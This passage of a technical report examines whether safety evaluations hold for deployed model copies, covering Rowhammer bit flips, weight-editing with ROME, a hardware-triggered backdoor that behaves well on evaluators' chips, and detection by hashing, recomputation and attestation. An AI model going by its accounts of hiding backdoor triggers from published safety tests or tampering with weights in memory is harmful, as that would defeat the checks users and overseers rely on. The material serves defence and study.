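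The researchers tested detection on ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights. In each model they flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in all, using software. The results depended on the length of the test text:

| Length of test text | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

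The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, which matches the average for 200 tokens, but five of the ten models scored lower. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix also caught every tested version of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make a model comply with harmful requests. Those tests used only one model, Llama 3.2 3B.

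Testing a model on a fixed text can't reveal damage to weights that the model doesn't use to process that text. For example, a model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the test may never read the rows for tokens missing from the text. The test could miss more damage in mixture-of-experts models, because the text may leave some experts idle. The experiment didn't test this, since all ten of its models were dense.

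Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that operators could check less often because Rowhammer is slow. They cite the GPUHammer experiments, in which finding a usable flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. That argument is now out of date, since GPUThor's whole attack took about a minute on the same card with ECC off.

### What attestation covers

In attestation, the hardware signs a report of the software and settings it started with. NVIDIA combines attestation with confidential computing, in which the model runs inside a protected virtual machine that the host computer's administrators can't inspect.

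NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a procedure for releasing the key to a model that arrives encrypted. A program inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to an outside service. The service compares the evidence with a list of approved values and releases the key to the weights only if it matches.

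Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the system should stop anyone with privileged access to the host, storage or network from using normal administrative tools to read the weights or decrypted memory. It doesn't protect against faulty software inside the virtual machine, side channels (leaks through timing, for example) or physical attacks, so it gives no assurance against somebody who can tamper with the machine itself. The operator can still switch the machine off.

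Neither list mentions bit flips. Rowhammer is hard to classify because an ordinary program causes a physical change in the memory. NVIDIA promises "execution integrity", by which it means that attestation verifies the software before the service releases any keys. A later bit flip in a weight doesn't change what the hardware measured at the start, so a second attestation report would look the same as the first.

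Encrypting memory keeps others from reading the data, but detecting a change requires an additional stored check. NVIDIA's threat model doesn't specify whether GPU memory has one.

Without such a check, encryption could even make accidental flips more harmful. Suppose the hardware encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, using a method that scrambles each block as a unit. One flipped bit then turns the whole block into random data when the chip decrypts it. The block holds eight 16-bit weights, and each has an even chance of ending up with its top exponent bit set. The chance that at least one does is

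1 − (1/2)^8 ≈ 99.6%,

compared with about one in 16 for a random flip in unencrypted weights. An attacker could no longer make a small, chosen change, but almost any flip would do serious damage.

### Recomputing answers on trusted hardware

An operator can also recompute a sample of answers on a machine known to be sound. In principle this catches errors from any source, including the weights, the KV cache, the arithmetic and the program. But rounding differences make healthy machines give different answers too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the most probable token.

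The DiFR method removes most of this variation by fixing the random choices. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. A common way to pick a token is to add a random number *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and take the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *Tgᵢ*.

If the server and the verifier start from the same random seed, they use the same values of *gᵢ*. More than 98% of tokens then match on healthy machines. Where they don't, the verifier calculates how far the server's token falls short of its own choice:

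*d* = *z*(verifier's token) − *z*(server's token).

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.02 for "large" and 5.01 for "big". If the server chose "big", then *d* is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. Rounding would not explain a difference of 3. The verifier averages *d* over many tokens, counting it as zero when the server and verifier choose the same token, and compares the average with the range found on healthy hardware.

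Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models and measured detection by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Detection of weights compressed to 4 bits reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For the two 8-billion-weight models, detecting a KV cache compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The third model, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, varied more between types of GPU. When the researchers accepted all of this variation as healthy, the standard score missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The score caught small changes like these when the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the server.

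Comparing a model's activations takes fewer tokens than comparing its outputs. In a second version of DiFR, the server also sends a short fingerprint of its activations, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared activations from a Mac and an NVIDIA GPU, using a Qwen model with seven billion weights. Compressing the model changed the activations clearly more than switching machines did.

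The DiFR experiments did not include bit flips. Compression changes nearly all the weights slightly, so almost every token provides some evidence. A flip that turns the output into nonsense should be even easier to detect than compression. An attack like TFL, which changes the answers to a few chosen questions, is harder to detect. If one request in 100,000 contains such a question and the operator rechecks 1% of answers, about ten million requests will pass before the first false answer is rechecked. TFL seems to damage other knowledge too, which might reveal it sooner, but nobody has published a test of this.

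The verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, with three to five times the throughput of generating it, so rechecking 1% of answers would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the computation. The operator has to keep separate scores for each machine, since an overall average would hide one faulty copy. At a 1% recheck rate, a copy that generates 1,000 tokens a second takes 30 seconds to supply 300 tokens for rechecking and about eight minutes to supply 5,000.

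If healthy machines always gave identical results, the verifier could look for exact matches instead of using averages. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that makes serving repeatable by generating text in the usual way, verifying it, and going back when the results differ. Both steps use the same model, so a damaged weight would affect both, and detecting the damage would still require a comparison on another machine.

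### Attacking the program and leaving the weights alone

A model's weights can be intact while the program that uses them is damaged. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked neural networks that a compiler had turned into stand-alone programs. They flipped bits only in the machine code that carries out each step of the calculation.

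In one example, the code compares each thread's number with a limit so that surplus threads skip the calculation. A single bit flip makes the code compare a different value, which is always very large, in place of the thread's number. Every thread then skips the calculation, and the layer computes nothing.

The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights. The researchers trained ten networks of the same structure on random noise, compiled them, and looked for bits that ruined all ten when flipped. About 70% of those bits also ruined the victim's network, compared with about 2% of bits picked at random. The search took an average of 41 hours per program, but an attacker can reuse the result on any network with that structure and compiler.

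They then carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a computer with DDR4 memory, running it five times on each of nine image classifiers. An average of 1.4 flips reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, and no program crashed. Integer weights offered little protection, since the attack needed at most 1.6 flips on average against networks that used them.

A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Including the code in the hash adds little computation, because even the largest program in the study had only about 330 kilobytes of code. But the routine that checks the hash is also code, and *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, shows that one flip can make a program skip the comparison.

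BitShield is a defence that checks for abnormal patterns in the network's calculations, which can reveal damage to the weights or the code. It also computes a checksum of the code and uses it as a key to decode numbers that the monitoring needs. If an attacker changes the code, the key is wrong and the monitoring raises an alarm. BitShield stopped 97.5% of attacks on average and slowed the programs it protected by 2.5%.

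Both studies used image models on ordinary processors. The programs that run language models on GPUs also sit in memory, but these experiments don't show how easily an attacker could damage them. Accidental flips are much less likely to hit the code than the weights. One compiled ResNet-50 had about 310,000 bits of code and 750 million bits of weights, so about one random flip in 2,400 would hit the code.

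### Faults, delays and costs compared

The figures below come from different models and hardware. The overheads for hashing GPU memory and recomputing answers are the estimates given above.

| Check | What it catches | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash at loading | Changes to the file before loading | None, but it misses all later changes | Up to 26 seconds for 8.6 GB on a main processor |
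| Hash of GPU memory every minute | Any changed weight | Up to a minute | At least 0.08% of the time for 140 GB, and about 2.6% at the hashing speed of one workstation GPU |
| SILK | Changes to data in outside memory | Stops the result before it leaves the chip | 0.41% more time in simulation, and a new chip |
| LM-Fix with 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% of single flips in weights | Stops the answer before the user sees it | 1.0–7.7% more time |
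| Attestation | Unapproved software or settings at the start | Stops the model before it gets the key | Suitable hardware and a key service |
| Recomputing 1% of answers | Compressed weights or cache and sampling errors; untested on bit flips | Hundreds to thousands of rechecked tokens per machine | About 0.2–0.3% more computation, and a trusted machine |
| BitShield | 97.5% of attacks on code or weights | Checks while the program runs | 2.5% more time |

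LM-Fix and recomputation can also catch faulty arithmetic, because they compare the results of calculations. But they only catch a mistake that happens during a check, so they will usually miss a GPU that makes one mistake in millions of operations. The matrix multiplication checksums that ByteDance used in training are better suited to such faults, because they can check each multiplication as it happens.

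## What a test result says about the copy that runs

Most of these checks compare a running model with something the operator already trusts, such as a stored hash or a second machine. A safety evaluation by itself does not include this comparison. Evaluators test one copy of a model, and developers and users expect the deployed copies to behave the same way.

### Four premises

The step from "this model passed" to "the deployed copy will behave this way" depends on four premises:

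1. The server loaded the same file that the evaluators tested.
2. The model stayed unchanged in memory.
3. The hardware computed its answers correctly.
4. Every copy in the fleet is alike.

Even if all four are true, users may ask for things the tests didn't cover, but that problem would also exist on perfect hardware.

The weights file can differ from the one tested if somebody replaces or damages it, or if a third party compresses the weights unfaithfully. A signed hash would reveal a replaced or damaged file, but attestation may not, because the report for a protected virtual machine often covers only the firmware and perhaps the operating-system kernel, which load before the model.

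Rowhammer attacks and accidental bit flips that ECC fails to correct can both change the model in memory. Here, "the model" includes the program's code and the KV cache, since a flip in either can change answers without changing the hash of the weights.

A worn GPU can make errors during an evaluation as well as afterwards. Random errors usually lower a model's scores, so in a test of dangerous abilities they can make the model look safer than it is. The risk is small for any single evaluation. At the incident rates that Meta and ByteDance recorded in training, a 1,000-GPU-hour evaluation has between a 1 in 3,500 and a 1 in 1,500 chance of including a detectable incident.

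Nearly all of these faults also make the copies differ, since a fault usually affects one machine. Copies can also differ when every machine is healthy. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and McAllister (2025) writes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* that the company holds all three to strict standards of equivalence. Because rounding differs between chips, those standards can't require identical bits, so the developer has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

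In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that relies on these differences. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a model that uses external software tools the way the attacker wants, but only on certain hardware. The BF16 sum 256 + 1 + 1, which comes to 256 or 258 depending on the order of addition, illustrates the principle. If later weights subtract 256 and multiply the remainder by a large number, the result is zero on one kind of chip and a strong signal on another. This happens even with the right file, intact memory and no defective chips. Evaluators who used a different kind of chip would see a well-behaved model.

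Some security documents state parts of the assumption explicitly. The Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation, published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, divides integrity into layers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes one layer as covering the hardware platform, another the software that should have been loaded, and another whether the running system still matches what somebody verified. These layers come close to the premises about the file and the memory. The hardware layer covers whether the machine can serve as a root of trust, the component on which trust in everything else depends, but a machine can pass that check and still have a multiplier that returns wrong products.

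### Faults that occur before the tests

An error during training becomes part of the checkpoint, so evaluators test the damaged weights. If the model passes, the result still applies to the weights that go into service, and all four premises can hold.

Such a fault instead weakens claims about how the developer produced the model. For example, a developer might argue that a model will refuse harmful requests because earlier models trained by the same method did. In the experiments on faulty nodes, hardware errors changed many of a model's answers with little change in accuracy, but so did reshuffling the training data, so this argument is weak even on hardware without faults. A developer might also argue that a model can't explain how to make a weapon because that information was removed from the training data. Hardware faults hardly affect this second argument, because a random error can't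 supply missing knowledge.

Claims about training matter most for behaviour too rare for tests to reveal, because there is little other evidence about it. They also matter to an outside inspector who repeats part of a training run to check the developer's account. If a GPU made an error in the original run, the inspector's weights would differ from the developer's, and the inspector could mistake an honest account for a false one.

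A developer may also test an early checkpoint and then continue training. A fault in the later training steps changes the model after the test, as a bit flip in a server's memory would.

### How many prompts a test needs

An operator could repeat the safety tests on the copies in service. How well this works depends on how many answers the damage affects. If it spoils a share *p* of answers, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is

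(1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of answers affected | Chance that 100 prompts miss it | Chance that 10,000 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 5 |
| One in 100 | 37% | Practically zero | 299 |
| One in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99% | About 3 million |

A few prompts are enough to catch a model that outputs nonsense half the time, but a test of 10,000 prompts will probably miss a backdoor triggered by one input in a million. Running 3 million prompts with 200-token answers would take about a week on a copy that generates 1,000 tokens a second. The operator would have to repeat the test for every copy and after each new opportunity for an attack.

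The table's figures also hold only if the prompts reach the damaged copy. If a service has 1,000 copies and sends each request to a random one, a copy that spoils half its answers affects one answer in 2,000. A 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer then requires about 6,000 prompts. Sending five prompts directly to each copy requires 5,000 prompts and also identifies the faulty machine.

Healthy copies also make mistakes, so one wrong answer does not show that a copy is damaged. Suppose a healthy copy gets 10% of questions wrong and a damaged one gets 15% wrong. Distinguishing them takes about 470 questions if the operator accepts a 5% chance of missing the damage and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At that rate, testing 1,000 healthy copies would produce about 50 false alarms. Reducing them to one takes about 920 questions per copy. The operator can avoid much of the noise from ordinary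 mistakes by comparing each answer with that of a trusted machine using the same random choices.

Random prompts are a poor way to look for a deliberate trigger. An attacker who picks a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^20 possibilities, so any practical number of random prompts would probably miss the right one. A tester who guesses the attacker's aim has a much better chance. For example, the TFL attack changed a model's answer about the highest mountain in the world, and one question on that subject would reveal the change.

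Side effects may also make current attacks detectable. If TFL damages Llama-3.1-8B's factual knowledge as much as its TriviaQA score suggests, about 40 trivia questions would be enough to detect the attack at the same 5% error rates. These questions would not detect a more precise attack that left factual knowledge intact.

### Weights altered after loading

On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a study of what happens when someone changes a model's weights on a running server. NVIDIA was its partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). CNN reported the story first, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

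The researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate medical help. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the study, adds that the attack can take less than a minute and that users would not notice it. That figure is unlikely to include the time needed to break into the server.

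A doctor can recognise bad advice about chest pain, so a set of medical questions might catch it. An altered forecast is harder to catch because nobody knows the correct probability of an invasion, and 30% looks as reasonable as 15%. The change would show up only in a comparison with an unaltered copy. According to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), Eclypsium also warns that a small change could make a model that writes code choose unsafe components or weaken its security checks. A tester could easily mistake a few such choices for ordinary errors.

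The attack requires access to one of two small computers inside the server, according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's story. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a card that handles network traffic and storage for the main processor. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators control the server remotely. Certain protections also have to be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The attack did not use Rowhammer or involve accidental bit flips. Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

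Such access is hard to get but plausible. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers report 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software and nine working exploits they built for them. Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael showed how to bypass the check meant to stop unapproved software from starting on an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU, then attacked the host's memory from the card. Neither result shows how many data centres are exposed.

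Eclypsium's study argues that the usual security checks leave an "integrity gap", as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026). After the operator verifies and loads a model, a component with enough privileges can alter it, so the operator can't assume that the model stays unchanged in memory.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a platform for verifying the hardware and firmware of AI servers. NVIDIA announced its own security platform around the same time. But two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. The demonstrations show that targeted changes are possible, but two selected examples can't show how reliably the method works or how much else it damages.

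NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory protections block the attack. This is compatible with Eclypsium's account, in which the attack works only when certain protections are off. It is unclear how often operators leave them off. The IOMMU is a standard protection against attacks from cards such as a DPU. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that it is off by default in the BIOS, a computer's basic settings.

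An operator can check for damage without trusting every chip by recomputing a model's answers on a different machine and comparing the results. The comparison misses damage only if both machines are wrong in the same way. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, writes that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without vouching for the chips it runs on. That is too strong if it means that every chip must be beyond suspicion.

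### Easier ways to alter a model

An attacker who controls a server has simpler options than flipping bits. They can replace the model file, change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or edit the answers before users see them.

Ordinary software can also rewrite the weights in GPU memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, did this in a laboratory with a malicious add-on written in Python, the language that most AI programs use. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a tool for detecting such changes. The add-on used Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which replaces a table of weights *W* with

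*W′* = *W* + *uv*ᵀ,

where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. For an input *h*, the layer's output changes by *u* multiplied by the single number *v*ᵀ*h*. The attacker chooses *v* so that this number is large for one subject and close to zero for others. For instance, if it is 1 for questions about a certain mountain and 0.01 for everything else, the edit is a hundred times stronger on that subject.

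This kind of edit changes a whole table at once. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, far more than Rowhammer could change in a controlled way, but a program with permission to write to the memory can change them all in a moment.

An attacker may not need to run a program on the server. In August 2026 NVIDIA patched a serious flaw in its NemoClaw software after researchers used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program for running language models locally, and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour (eSecurity Planet, *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, 2026).

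The objection is right about attackers who already control the machine, including the one in BridgeHammer. It is weaker against the Rowhammer attacks on GPU page tables. These attacks start from an unprivileged program on a shared GPU, and the attacker gains control by flipping bits. After that, the attacker can use any of the simpler methods.

An attacker might also go to the extra effort of changing weights in memory to avoid detection. A replaced file stays on disk, where a later hash would reveal it, while a change in memory disappears when the operator reloads the model. The same is true of a ROME edit made in memory, so stealth is not a reason to choose Rowhammer over ROME.

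The objection affects which defences an operator should pay for first. It doesn't justify applying the test result to the running copy, because a changed weight differs from the tested one whether a malicious program rewrote it or Rowhammer flipped a bit in it.

### Software errors in serving Claude

Faulty software probably alters models in service more often than faulty hardware does. In the best-documented example, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic published McAllister's account of them on 17 September.

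The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to the wrong servers. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to Winsome Marketing. A change in how the system distributed requests then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The system tended to send users back to the same servers, and about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, received at least one degraded response.

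The second bug was a wrong setting on TPU servers that caused errors during token generation, so some answers contained odd characters or broken code. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* dates it to 25–28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1 and to 25 August–2 September for Sonnet 4. The third bug, which came from the compiler that prepares the program for TPUs, made the system select poorer output more often than it should have.

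None of the three bugs required a damaged weight or a defective chip. The routing bug broke the premise that all copies are alike, because the answer depended on which server received the request. The other two made working hardware carry out the wrong calculation, so the premise about correct computation has to cover the serving software as well as the chip.

A rough comparison supports the objection. A service with 10,000 copies would have an estimated 200 to 470 hardware incidents a year. If each faulty GPU stayed in use for a month, 0.2% to 0.4% of copies would be using one at any time. The routing bug's peak of 16% is roughly 40 to 100 times higher. This compares one company's worst hour with an average that depends on the assumed month of use. However, most answers from a copy with a faulty GPU would be correct, which widens the gap.

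Changing the number format is another common reason the running copy differs from the tested one. Unlike a hardware fault, compressing a model to 4 bits affects every copy that uses the compressed file. An evaluator can account for this by testing the compressed version, provided the operator discloses the compression.

The Claude case also makes the objection less reassuring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems first looked like normal variation in quality. Anthropic admitted that they had gone unnoticed internally for too long (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, the company announced that it had found the causes and taken measures against each (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). If errors affecting up to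 16% of requests can be that hard to identify, a faulty GPU behind one copy in a thousand could go undetected for much longer.

Software errors can be easier to investigate than hardware faults because the same bug usually affects every machine with the same settings, so engineers can reproduce it elsewhere. A worn chip, however, may be the only one in the fleet that makes its particular mistake. The public record is also biased towards software, because companies can publish detailed accounts only of faults they have found.

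Users have even less information, because they see only the answers. When answers seem worse, users can't tell whether the cause is a changed model, a software bug, a hardware fault or a run of bad luck. In April 2026 Anthropic published another account of quality problems, this time in Claude Code, and Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled subscriptions and felt misled by the company's earlier responses.

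### Accidents and attackers

Most random flips did little or no harm in the injection studies, which is a good reason not to worry about every accidental flip.

An operator can also estimate the rate of accidents. Past incidents help predict future ones if the chips and workload stay similar, and tests on a sample of machines provide evidence about the others. The operator can multiply the rate by the average harm to decide whether a check is worthwhile. The estimate may be poor, as it is for memory errors that escape ECC, but better measurements would improve it.

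The same average is no guide to an attack. The SBFA search found 40 single flips that could each break Qwen3-14B. The model has about 237 billion bits in BF16, so a random flip has a chance of about one in six billion of hitting any of the 40. An attacker who has run the search knows where they are. (Random flips that hit a top exponent bit can also break the model, but they are easier to notice.)

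An attacker planning a backdoor can also read the published safety tests and choose a trigger that none of them contains, whereas a worn multiplier makes the same errors whether or not the input comes from an evaluator. For such a backdoor, the one-in-a-million row of the table overstates the chance of detection.

The likelihood of an attack depends mainly on who can run programs on the machine, which protections are on, and what an attacker would gain. Some of the difficulty can be measured, such as the days of preparation that ECC adds to a GPUThor attack. But no incident count gives the probability that somebody will try, and a year without a known attack is weak evidence that none happened when a reload erases the traces.

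Operators need different checks for faults that affect many answers and for changed weights that rarely affect one. Recomputing a random sample of answers works well for detecting the first kind, and the chance of detection depends on how often the fault affects an answer. Hashing the weights in GPU memory detects a changed weight even if it affects only one answer in a billion, because the hash doesn't depend on the question asked.
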